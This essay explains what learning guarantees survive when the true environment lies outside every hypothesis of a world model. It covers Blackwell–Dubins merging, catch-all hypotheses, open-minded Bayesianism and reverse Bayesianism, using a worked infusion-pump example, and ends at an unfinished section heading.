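# Non-realizability: what can be guaranteed when the true environment lies outside every hypothesis of a world model

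## What does it mean for the true environment to lie outside every hypothesis?

Non-realizability means that none of the hypotheses a reasoner weighs against the evidence is the true description of its environment. The reasoner may be a person, a statistical procedure or a computer program. Statisticians call this misspecification, and it is common. Few people who fit a straight line to data, for example, believe that the underlying relationship is exactly linear. But many of the best-known guarantees in learning theory assume that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, said on the podcast AXRP that "virtually all theoretical research" in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards, makes this assumption. With Alexander Appel, she developed infra-Bayesianism, one of several proposals for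 avoiding this assumption.

### The basic terms, and a pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a low or a high setting. Its designers want to know how often the high setting harms a patient. They write a world model, a mathematical description of how the pump's output affects the patient. The model has two variables, the setting and the outcome (harm or no harm), and the designers consider two possible harm rates at the high setting, 0.001 and 0.01.

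A hypothesis is a complete candidate description of the environment. It gives the probability of every outcome that might follow anything the reasoner might do. A prior is the set of weights, adding up to one, that the reasoner puts on the hypotheses before seeing evidence. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one again.

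The hypothesis class is the set of descriptions the reasoner can give any weight. In the pump example, it has two members. Real classes are far larger, but none includes every possible environment. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a post that introduces infra-Bayesianism, attributes this limit to the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no learner does well on every possible problem.

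The setting is realizable if the true environment is among the model's hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero. The phrase comes from Kalai and Lehrer's *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, which studies two players in an endlessly repeated game. If each player gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy, both eventually predict the play accurately and settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain by switching strategies.

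The pump's designers have no grain of truth. Some patients take a second drug, and the harm depends on it: at the high setting the rate is 0.001 without the second drug and 0.2 with it. The model has no variable for that drug. The overall rate therefore moves with the share of patients who take it, and that share differs between the trial and ordinary use. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Patients taking the second drug | Overall harm rate at the high setting |
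|---|---|---|
| Trial | 1% | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.00299 |
| Deployment | 30% | 0.70 × 0.001 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.0607 |

The deployment rate is about twenty times the trial rate and six times the worse of the two rates the designers considered.

### What a grain of truth buys

The central result is a theorem on the merging of opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Two observers, with priors P and Q over infinite sequences of observations, watch the same sequence and update on it. Suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does. Then, with Q-probability one, the observers' forecasts of the entire remaining future become arbitrarily close.

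If Q is the true process instead of a second observer, the theorem becomes a guarantee about learning. Its condition holds whenever the prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true hypothesis some positive weight w. The reasoner's overall probability for any event is then at least w times the event's true probability, so it is positive whenever the true probability is.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, give a proof that uses only bets. If the forecasts fail to merge, then infinitely often the two observers disagree, by at least a fixed margin, about an event that will resolve in finite time. Each time, they can make a bet from which both expect to gain a dollar. By the law of large numbers, each is certain of winning an average of a dollar per bet in the long run. So Q gives positive probability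 to a long run in which P's holder loses on average, while P gives it probability zero, which contradicts absolute continuity.

The guarantee covers only the path the reasoner actually follows. As Gelb notes, an agent whose forecasts have merged with the truth may still be wrong about what it would have seen had it acted differently. A hospital that always runs its pumps at the low setting can forecast its patients' outcomes more and more accurately while learning nothing about how patients would do at the high setting.

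Miller and Sanchirico wrote their proof as a warning that absolute continuity is a much stronger condition than it seems. An observer who regards all infinite sequences of coin flips as equally likely may look open-minded, but is certain that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.51, the observer's forecasts will stay wrong forever. Restricting everybody to a shared countable list of possibilities can restore the condition, but Miller and Sanchirico argue that most of the learning has already happened once everybody agrees on the list.

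The Blackwell–Dubins theorem can fail to apply even when a prior covers every possible bias of a coin, because a smooth prior gives each single value probability zero, including the true one. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two observers with such priors. One starts out expecting heads with probability 0.11, the other with probability 0.89, and the true bias is 0.65. The two observers still converge, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. After 600 flips, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, on a scale where 1 is complete disagreement. *Compatible Measures and Merging* covers a weaker form of merging, which requires agreement only about the near future, at almost all times, and gives many cases where this happens without absolute continuity.

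Outside these favourable cases there is no general guarantee. Gelb's post shows how results can vary with two examples built on Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). The rule follows from assuming independent flips of a coin with a fixed bias, all biases being equally likely beforehand. If the sequence strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast converges to one half, which misses the pattern but is the best approximation in the class of fixed-bias coins. If the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. At the end of each block, the rule gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that filled that block, but the next block, which is longer than the whole history before it, contains only the other outcome. Both sequences lie outside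 the class, and a reasoner who has only the class to go on cannot tell beforehand which kind of failure to expect.

### Wrong weights, wrong parameters, missing causes

A model can be wrong in ways that differ a good deal in what they cost and in how one repairs them.

Suppose first that the pump's true harm rate is 0.01, with no second drug anywhere, and that the designers gave this hypothesis a weight of only one in a million. The true hypothesis is present but has too little weight, and evidence corrects this with a bounded loss in forecasting. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, explains the bound by treating hypotheses as experts and weights as trust. Each forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The Bayesian mixture gives any run of data at least w times the probability given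 by an expert with prior weight w, so its total loss exceeds that expert's by at most log(1/w). *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports a bound of the same form for Bayesian predictors whose prior contains the truth. With w at one in a million, the excess loss is at most 13.8 in natural logarithms, however many patients follow. At these two rates, the evidence brings the odds back to even after about 980 patients at the high setting, on average. Around ten of those patients will have been harmed by then, even though the forecasting loss is bounded.

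A model can also have the right form but lack the right parameter value. Suppose the true rate is a constant 0.003, again with no second drug. The class doesn't include that rate, and reweighting 0.001 and 0.01 cannot add it. Adding more rates, or allowing every rate from 0 to 1, can fix this without changing the form of the model.

In the pump example as it stands, the hypotheses are missing a variable, and adding more rates would not fix that. A class containing every constant rate would include 0.00299, which describes the trial outcomes correctly as long as exactly 1% of patients take the second drug, and 0.0607, the rate in deployment. But no single hypothesis in the class would fit both trial and deployment, and none would include the variable that changed between them. The designers could make a similar mistake by leaving out a causal link, if they recorded the second drug but assumed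 in every hypothesis that it doesn't affect harm. In what follows, "unwritten structure" means a variable or causal link that affects outcomes in the world but appears in no hypothesis.

Giving the true environment the wrong weight still leaves it inside the class, unless the weight is exactly zero, which amounts to leaving the hypothesis out. A wrong parameter or missing structure can put it outside. The bound on excess loss holds even then, because it compares the reasoner only with the hypotheses in the class, whether or not any of them is true. But if all of those hypotheses predict badly, the reasoner can do nearly as well as the best of them and still predict badly. According to *Embedded Agency*, without realizability the weights can oscillate forever, probabilities may be miscalibrated, estimates of averages and hidden variables may be poor, and the reasoner may fail to identify the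 causal structure.

### Why the real world is outside the class

One standard argument, made by Appel and Kosoy (2025) in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, is that a class rich enough to hold the exact laws of physics would be too big to work with, if only because computing what the physical world does takes far more computation than the agent has. A reasoner has to work with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the reasoner. Gelb calls this problem irreflexivity. Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because every hypothesis in the class has low complexity and the prior therefore gives probability one to the world having it too.

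Faster computers may not close the gap. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Their core argument is that the world grows more complex as the computing power available to simulate it grows. The hypothesis is an unproven conjecture about real problems.

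It can also be unclear whether the true environment is "outside" every hypothesis. *Embedded Agency* points out that a small agent might know the correct laws of physics and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. The right description would then be in its head, in some sense. But a Bayesian hypothesis has to state a probability for each observation, and a description can't supply those probabilities if nobody can compute its consequences.

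A commenter under Gelb's post asked why a hypothesis that is too hard to simulate should also be too hard to learn. The commenter imagined a learner trying to identify an unknown function that assigns a number to every graph, a graph being a set of points with lines between some of them. The function gives either the size of the largest clique, a group of points in which every pair shares a line, or the size of the largest independent set, a group in which no pair does. No known efficient method computes either number on large graphs. Yet a learner who may choose which graphs to ask about can identify the function with one question, by asking about a graph of n points with every possible line drawn in. The largest clique in that graph has n points, and the largest independent set has one. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning must come from the complexity of the whole class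 of hypotheses, not from that of the individual hypotheses.

Kosoy granted the point but called it mostly immaterial. She replied that a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate, outside contrived examples. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could find a class that people can specify in practice, that a learner can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. A learning algorithm is useful because its builders do not already know what it has to find out, so its class must be broad and mostly uninformative.

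The commenter seems right that "too complex to simulate" does not imply "impossible to identify". But identifying the function is not enough for forecasting. The learner in the example can identify its function after one question, yet still cannot predict what number the next large graph will get. Kosoy's reply is a judgement of plausibility, and it shifts the argument from the computation needed to run a hypothesis to the difficulty of writing down a hypothesis class that contains the truth. The second difficulty matters more for unwritten structure.

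The other standard argument is that the world contains the agent. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, and as *Embedded Agency* puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Prediction can fail even when the agent has enough space for the model. The essay gives the example of someone mapping the final route of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route. No map is correct, because each map changes the road. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this containment in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment is a computer able to run any algorithm, and the agent is a program running in a finite part of it. The environment necessarily has greater capacity than any agent inside it, however large the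 agent is.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) partly solves the problem of self-reference. It constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies of Bayesian players who reason about that same class. Players who draw their beliefs from this class can therefore have a grain of truth about one another. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. It randomizes its answers where a definite answer would produce a paradox. The strategies are only limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce approximations that converge on the right answer, but there is no way to tell how close they are at any stage. Reasoning about oneself is therefore not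 hopeless in principle, and much of the practical obstacle is the size of the computation.

Neither argument is needed in the pump example, because the missing variable takes only two values and a designer could have added it in one line. *General agents contain world models* (2025) lists complexity, shortage of data, the openness of real systems, and confounding (the influence of hidden common causes) among the limits on learning accurate models. The second drug is a case of openness, because it came from outside the system the designers had in mind, and more computing power would not have added it to the model.

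### The two parts of a safety proof

Suppose the designers now prove that the pump is safe enough, meaning that among 1,000 patients at the high setting, the expected number harmed is at most 10. Their proof is that one hypothesis gives an expected number of 1 and the other gives 10, so any weighting of the two gives a number from 1 to 10.

This derivation shows that if the environment is one of the two in the class, then the expected number harmed is at most 10. Anyone can check it using the model alone, without seeing a patient, and no fact about patients can make it invalid. To reach a conclusion about real patients, the designers also need the empirical claim that the model fits the world. The same distinction between proof and empirical claim applies to proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which rest on proofs relative to a world model. Kosoy refers to this distinction when she says on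 AXRP that anyone who wants alignment to be provable "in some mathematical model" will have to deal with non-realizability.

Under non-realizability, the proof's derivation is still valid, but its premise that one of the hypotheses matches the true environment is false. This premise was false in both the trial and deployment. In the trial, the harm rate was 0.00299, which matched neither hypothesis, yet the expected number of patients harmed was about 3, well under the bound. In deployment, about 61 patients in 1,000 are harmed. The bound requires only a harm rate of no more than 0.01, which is a weaker condition than realizability. The trial met this condition, but deployment did not, because more patients were taking a drug that the proof did not represent.

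## Can a catch-all hypothesis stand in for theories nobody has thought of?

The pump's designers divided all their weight between two harm rates and kept none for the possibility that both were wrong. They could also have put weight on a catch-all hypothesis, which states that every hypothesis formulated so far is false. The list would then cover every logical possibility. Giving the catch-all some weight also follows what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which reserves probabilities of zero and one for logical falsehoods and logical truths. But updating the weights with Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the catch-all doesn't specify one.

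### The missing likelihood

Let H1 to Hn be the formulated hypotheses, Hc the catch-all and E the evidence. The likelihood of a hypothesis, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Its posterior, P(H | E), is its probability once the evidence is in. For any formulated hypothesis Hi, Bayes' theorem gives

P(Hi | E) = P(Hi) P(E | Hi) / [P(H1) P(E | H1) + … + P(Hn) P(E | Hn) + P(Hc) P(E | Hc)]

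The hypothesis that the harm rate is 0.01 fixes the probability of finding three harmed patients in a thousand, but the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", does not. Its likelihood, P(E | Hc), is an average of the likelihoods of all the unformulated hypotheses, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate that average without having the hypotheses. The denominator of every posterior includes this likelihood, so all the posteriors are undetermined. The philosopher Wesley Salmon called the question of the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", as Rowbottom reports in *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, because answering it would require us to predict the future history of science.

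Suppose H1 and H2 have priors of 0.45 each and the catch-all has the remaining 0.1. The evidence has probability 0.2 under H1 and 0.02 under H2. The posteriors then depend on what one plugs in for the catch-all:

| P(E &#124; Hc) | Posterior of H1 | Posterior of H2 | Posterior of Hc | H1 : H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0 | 10 : 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.756 | 0.076 | 0.168 | 10 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.045 | 0.503 | 10 : 1 |

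In the top row, the evidence doubles the probability of H1, from 0.45 to 0.91. In the bottom row, it barely changes it. So a reasoner who can't assign a value to P(E | Hc) can't tell whether E supports H1 strongly or hardly at all. The ratio of H1's posterior to H2's is ten to one in every row, because their shared denominator cancels.

### Comparing only the theories at hand

Most of the responses build on that surviving ratio. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, proposed in 1970 that scientists reason about a limited list of "seriously proposed" hypotheses and extend it as new ones appear. In his view, which he called tempered personalism, probabilities are personal degrees of belief, but certain conditions, including open-mindedness, temper them to make them fit for science. Shimony included a catch-all to represent open-mindedness and advised against giving the catch-all a numerical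 prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, agree. They argue that people usually set a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, and that this can't be done for the catch-all because it doesn't come from a theory.

Salmon retreated further and considered only theories that somebody has conceived. A scientist can then report that H1 is ten times as probable as H2 without mentioning the catch-all.

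Rowbottom objects that this kind of relative confirmation has no obvious connection to being close to the truth. The ten-to-one ratio in the table holds whether H1 has a probability of 0.91 or 0.45, and it would still hold if the catch-all had a probability of 0.99 and H1 less than 0.01. Somebody deciding whether to run a pump at its high setting needs to know how probable harm is, which a ratio between two accounts of the harm doesn't determine.

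Even the ratio can be unreliable. To work out how probable a theory makes the evidence, scientists usually have to build a model from the theory, such as a pendulum with a weightless rod and no friction, and they may not have thought of the model that would show what the theory really predicts. Rowbottom points out that the predictive power of classical mechanics remained unclear for more than a century after Newton, since some applications needed later reformulations of the theory. A theory can therefore compare badly with a rival only because nobody has yet worked out what follows from it.

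### Shaving new theories off the catch-all

A list of hypotheses that can grow needs a rule for assigning priors to new theories. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman discussed a rule he called "shaving off", which takes the new theory's prior out of the catch-all's and leaves the priors of the older theories unchanged.

Suppose that, after E has been observed, someone proposes H3, under which E was certain, and that H3 gets half of the catch-all's prior of 0.1. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.09 for H1, 0.009 for H2 and 0.05 for H3. If one of these three is true, their probabilities are 0.60, 0.06 and 0.34. Before H3 was proposed, the probability of H1, assuming that either H1 or H2 was true, was 0.91. It has fallen by a third without any new evidence, only because H3 was added. The rest of the catch-all has a prior of 0.05, and its likelihood is still unknown.

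Earman objected that each new theory draws its prior from a smaller remainder, so later theories start with ever lower priors. If each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth gets about one ten-thousandth. He also doubted that shaving off describes scientific revolutions, in which the new theory is so unlike the old ones that people may rethink all their probabilities.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

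Wenmackers and Romeijn formalized these ideas as open-minded Bayesianism. Their running example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses, a clean kitchen where each dish has a 1% chance of infection and a dirty one where the chance is 20%. All five dishes test positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is clean and one in 3,125 if it is dirty. If she started with equal priors, she should now think the dirty kitchen more than three million times as probable as the clean one. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may have been contaminated, which would make every test positive.

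It seems reasonable for her to count the five positive tests in favour of the new idea, but standard Bayesianism gives her no way to do so. A hypothesis outside the class has probability zero, and updating never raises a probability of zero. She also can't update on the five results again, because she has already taken them into account. Clark Glymour raised this second difficulty in 1980 as the problem of old evidence, which matters because facts that everyone already knew have often supported new theories in the history of science.

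In open-minded Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of probability functions over the possible evidence, and the catch-all is the set of all such functions outside the formulated hypotheses. The reasoner puts no weights on the functions in that set, so the catch-all has no single likelihood. For almost any evidence, some functions in the set give it a probability near zero and others a probability near one. The top and bottom rows of the table above are therefore roughly the limits for a catch-all with a prior of 0.1. If that prior is also unspecified, the posterior of H1 could be anything from just above 0 to 0.91.

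The system comes in three variants. A vocal reasoner writes symbols for the catch-all's unknown prior and likelihood and carries them through every calculation. A silent reasoner leaves the catch-all out and states every probability assuming that one of the formulated hypotheses is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a hybrid reasoner, who is vocal whenever a new hypothesis comes up and silent otherwise.

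All three reasoners need a second update rule beside Bayes' rule. When a new hypothesis joins the list and ends up with probability p, the reasoner multiplies the probability of every older hypothesis by 1 − p. This preserves the ratios among the older hypotheses, a condition economists call reverse Bayesianism. The vocal and hybrid reasoners calculate p by deciding what prior the new hypothesis would have had and then updating it on the old evidence. If the inspector gives contaminated strips the same prior as a dirty kitchen, they come out 3,125 times as probable, because they made the five positive tests certain. If she instead thinks contaminated strips are a thousand times rarer than dirty kitchens, the ratio falls to about three.

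Wenmackers and Romeijn say Earman's worry about dwindling priors doesn't arise here, because the catch-all's prior has no definite value and so can't run low. But this means the reasoner never assigns anything an unconditional probability. They "bite the bullet" and admit that their system gives norms only for what to believe on the assumption that the truth is already on the list. That may be enough for the inspector, since she mainly wants to know which of her explanations is best. A safety claim, however, needs the assumption to be true, or close enough to true.

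Another limit of the system matters more for unwritten structure. The catch-all contains every probability function over a fixed space of possible evidence. If the pump's records contain only the setting and the outcome, the catch-all includes every possible pattern of harm over time but no hypothesis about a second drug. The designers would have to add that drug to what they record before they could state that the high setting harms one in five patients who take it. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave such changes for further work and note that they are generally more radical than changes of theory.

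Rowbottom imagines a case in which a new theory changes the evidence too. Archaeologists in 1850 find murals full of ducks in the temples of a lost Iberian civilisation and conclude that the animals were sacred. In this story, rabbits died out long ago and nobody knows they existed. When somebody digs up rabbit remains, a young archaeologist realises that the murals show rabbits. Before that discovery, nobody could have recorded "the murals show rabbits" as an observation.

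### Whether an open mind finds the truth

A reasoner with a grain of truth and a fixed list of hypotheses eventually forecasts correctly, by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask whether open-minded reasoners have the same guarantee once somebody formulates the true hypothesis. They require accurate forecasts only of the next outcome, which is a weaker demand than accuracy about the whole future.

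A catch-all hypothesis can stand in for theories nobody has thought of if there is a limit on how many new hypotheses will ever arrive. After the last one arrives, the reasoner is an ordinary Bayesian whose list contains the truth. But the reasoner isn't told when the true hypothesis has arrived, and people may go on proposing false ones. If they do so forever, all the variants can fail.

The silent reasoner fails most easily, because nothing restricts the probability it gives to new hypotheses. Suppose each outcome is a one with probability 0.9 and a zero with probability 0.1, and the true hypothesis is on the list. Somebody keeps proposing new hypotheses under which the next outcome is certain to be a zero, and the reasoner gives each one a probability of 0.2 when it is proposed. Each time, the forecast for a zero is at least 0.2, twice the true probability, so the forecasts never converge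 to 0.1.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid reasoner can fail too, even if the catch-all has a definite prior and new hypotheses therefore have to share a limited amount of probability. The cause is overfitting, the practice of tailoring a hypothesis to data already seen. Suppose a coin is fair and the fair-coin hypothesis is on the list. After 20 flips, that hypothesis has given the observed sequence a probability of about one in a million, as it would any other sequence of 20. Someone who has seen the flips can then propose a hypothesis under which exactly this sequence was certain and the next flip is heavily biased. Even with a prior of one in 100,000, the new hypothesis becomes at least ten times as probable as the fair coin. The next such hypothesis will have a smaller prior, but its inventor can make up for that by waiting for a few more flips. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's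 construction, the forecasts go wrong infinitely often, whatever sequence the coin produces.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not rule out this result, because it applies to a prior fixed before the data arrive, and here the list of hypotheses depends on the data. The result is still surprising, since the true hypothesis keeps its prior throughout and the reasoner seems to have a grain of truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the greater danger is that later theories keep getting too much probability, rather than starting with too little to compete, as Earman feared.

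Their repair is a "forward-looking" reasoner. A new hypothesis still gets its prior probability from a limited reserve, but it gets no credit for fitting old data. The reasoner treats the hypothesis as if its past forecasts had matched the reasoner's own, and from then on the hypothesis gains or loses probability by its own forecasts. This restores convergence on the truth with probability one, once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. The result holds for any true hypothesis and any fixed scheme that determines which hypotheses people propose in response to which data and how much probability each one gets.

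The repair prevents old evidence from confirming a new theory, which Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to allow. Under the forward-looking rule, the five positive tests would not count as evidence for the inspector's idea about contaminated strips, and she would have to run more tests. This is a minor drawback when a test uses one more dish, but a serious one when each new observation is a patient.

Adding hypotheses can also make a reasoner's later beliefs differ from those it expected to hold. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) notes that a reasoner may give an event one probability on the supposition that certain data will arrive and a different one after they arrive, because its list of hypotheses has grown in the meantime. Its forecasts of each next outcome can still be multiplied into a single coherent probability measure. The proof for the forward-looking reasoner works by showing that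 this measure keeps a grain of truth.

None of these results applies before someone has formulated the true hypothesis. In the pump example, the guarantee begins only when someone thinks of the second drug.

### How much weight the catch-all deserves

A catch-all has a definite prior only if someone chooses one. Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that this prior should be large for fundamental science. He examined cases, including nineteenth-century work on heredity, in which scientists accepted a theory because they had ruled out every alternative they could think of. Later scientists preferred theories that the earlier ones had never conceived. Stanford infers that our best fundamental theories probably also have unconceived rivals that are at least as plausible on the present evidence. He recommends using our current theories to make predictions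 without believing that they are true.

Samuel Ruhmkorff quantifies the argument in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. When scientists eliminate a theory, its probability passes to those that remain, including the catch-all. If they eliminate every formulated theory except the best one, that theory's posterior is its prior divided by the sum of its prior and the catch-all's. If an unconceived rival is probably at least as plausible as the best theory, the catch-all should have at least as much probability as that theory, so the best theory's probability can never rise above about one half. Discovering one of the missing rivals doesn't raise this limit, because it gives no reason to think there are no more.

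Ruhmkorff doesn't accept Stanford's conclusion. He thinks the historical record supports at most the claim that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist, not that such alternatives exist in any given field today. He also objects that it is unclear which fields the argument covers. Stanford doesn't want to be sceptical of science in general, so he needs a way to tell which fields are likely to have unconceived alternatives. He could judge by whether the possibilities look fully explored, but in his historical cases they looked fully explored and weren't. A field's past failures are another possible guide, but modern genetics is so different from nineteenth-century theories of heredity that it is hard to see why those failures should count against genetics any more than against, say, chemistry.

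A logically complete list of hypotheses doesn't help either. Ruhmkorff divides explanations of the sun's apparent motion into those in which the earth's rotation explains all of it and those in which it doesn't. One of the two options must be true, but the second covers some arrangements in which the nearer stars would appear to shift over the year and others in which they wouldn't, so astronomers can't test it as they would test a theory.

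He thinks evidence against unconceived alternatives could still accumulate, for instance if a science remained stable for generations while people worked hard to find rivals to its theories. Today's scientists won't live to see that evidence. In the meantime, he tentatively favours letting scientists choose how optimistic or pessimistic to be about their best theories, partly because many of them may work better on a theory they believe. This may be a sensible policy for a scientific community, where optimists and pessimists pursue different leads, but it is less reassuring for the designers of one pump, whose patients could be harmed if the optimism is misplaced.

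Rowbottom drops the argument's inference from past to present and asks only what justifies confidence that a theory would keep its standing if all its unconceived rivals became known. This version of the challenge doesn't require assigning a prior probability to the catch-all.

Scientists sometimes support a theory by pointing out that nobody has found another that does the job, despite much effort. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger treat the number of suitable alternatives as unknown. They assume that the fewer there are, the more likely a search is to find none and the more likely the theory at hand is to fit the phenomena. Under these and some further conditions, they prove that a failed search raises the probability that the theory fits. A failed search can therefore be evidence against the catch-all, even though nobody can describe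 what the catch-all contains.

The strength of that evidence depends on the searchers, because a search can also fail when the problem is hard. Suppose serious alternatives are initially as likely to exist as not. If searchers would miss existing alternatives only 20% of the time, a failed search raises the probability that there are none from 0.5 to 0.83. If they would miss them 90% of the time, it rises only to 0.53. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) Stanford's history suggests that the rate of missed alternatives has been high in fundamental science, but it may be low elsewhere. A pump designer who simply can't think of another cause has hardly searched, but going through the drug's known interactions with a pharmacist would probably have turned up the second drug.

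### What the catch-all does for the pump

Suppose the designers give each of their two harm rates a prior of 0.45 and the catch-all 0.1. Their probability that the high setting harms the next patient is then 0.45 × 0.001 + 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.1x, where x is the probability of harm if the catch-all is true. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the expected number of harmed patients in a thousand is between about 5 and 105. The designers can no longer prove that this number is at most 10. This is an improvement because that bound is false in deployment, where the number is about 61.

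But 105 does not replace the lost bound. It limits only the number of patients the designers expect the pump to harm, given the weight they chose, and the pump could harm more. With a weight of 0.2 on the catch-all, the upper figure would be 204, and with no definite weight it would be nearly 1,000. The model provides no basis for choosing among these weights.

The catch-all can also prompt a search for new hypotheses, even if its prior is very small, when the formulated hypotheses fail badly enough. The food inspector's two hypotheses together gave her five positive tests a probability of about 0.00016. If she had given the catch-all a prior of only one in 10,000, its posterior could have been as high as 0.38. A low likelihood alone isn't enough reason to search, since even the true hypothesis about a fair coin gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a probability of about one in a million.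 There must also be some prospect of a hypothesis that would do much better without merely copying the data. Wenmackers and Romeijn's system does not determine when to search, but they suggest that a measure of how well the reasoner has been predicting could guide that decision.

In the pump's trial, such an alarm would probably not have gone off. If the pump harms 3 of 1,000 patients, the number expected at the trial rate, the probability of that result is 0.061 under the hypothesis of a 0.001 rate. Under the best-fitting constant rate, 0.003, it is 0.224, which is less than four times as high and too small a difference to cause concern. In deployment, about 6 of the first 100 patients are harmed. Even at a true rate of 0.01, the chance of six or more would be about one in 1,900, so the designers would have good reason to suspect that both of their hypotheses are wrong. By then the pump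 has harmed six people, and the designers still have to work out that the cause is a second drug.

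## How should beliefs change when a new hypothesis is written down?

When someone thinks of the second drug, the pump's designers have to add it to beliefs that didn't include it. Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone starts to consider a new possibility. Bayes' rule can't handle this change because updating on evidence can only shrink the space of possibilities, and awareness growth enlarges it.

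*A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy, 2022) describes the problem in two ways. If an ideal Bayesian has a probability for every possible proposition, including theories nobody has conceived, nothing can be new to it. If it has probabilities only for the propositions it has thought of, a new hypothesis stays at probability zero, like the food inspector's idea about contaminated strips.

### Splitting old possibilities and adding new ones

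Chloé de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, uses the example of someone holding a wrapped book. They think it is a novel or a collection of poems, and they have never heard of short stories. They might realise that poems can be in prose as well as in verse, which splits one possibility in two, or that any book can be a paperback or a hardback, which splits both. These are refinements, and each old possibility survives as a combination of finer ones. But if the person hears of short stories, the new possibility isn't part of either old one. If "novel" and "poems" were the whole list, the new possibility has to be added to it, which is an expansion.

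The second drug brings both kinds of change. Each patient's outcome splits according to whether the patient takes the drug, which is a refinement. The designers' list of hypotheses also expands, because it contained only constant harm rates and now needs ones in which the rate depends on the drug.

### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from two economists. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the probabilities of any two old possibilities keep the same ratio:

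P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

When Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded reasoners add a hypothesis, they keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4, and a new possibility C gets 0.2. Then A falls to 0.48 and B to 0.32, still in the ratio three to two. If C later turns out to be false, Bayes' rule restores 0.6 and 0.4, so adding a possibility is the exact reverse of ruling one out.

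Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a state specifies the consequence that every available action would have, so two actions with two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number from four to nine. Discovering a third action raises it from four to eight, because each old state splits in two. People can also discover that an action may have a consequence they had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. They knew about yellow fever, but not that the mosquitoes breeding in the bowls carried it.

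The main assumption is that someone who is indifferent between two bets that differ only in what they pay in the old states must remain indifferent after discovering new states. If A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.4, a person who cares only about the average payout is indifferent between a bet that pays two dollars if A is true and one that pays three dollars if B is true. Neither bet pays anything if C is true, so by the assumption the person must remain indifferent after discovering C. The odds between A and B must then stay at three to two.

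Romanovskiy thinks the ratio rule is plausible because it extends the conservatism of Bayesian learning to awareness growth. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe the Bayesian maxim for learning as roughly to change only the probabilities that the experience directly affects.

The rule does not determine the probability of the new possibility. Karni and Vierø answer that standard Bayesianism doesn't determine priors either. That is a fair defence of the rule as a theory of consistent choice, but the pump's designers mainly need to know the probability that the second drug is dangerous. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the model so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

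### Expecting to discover something

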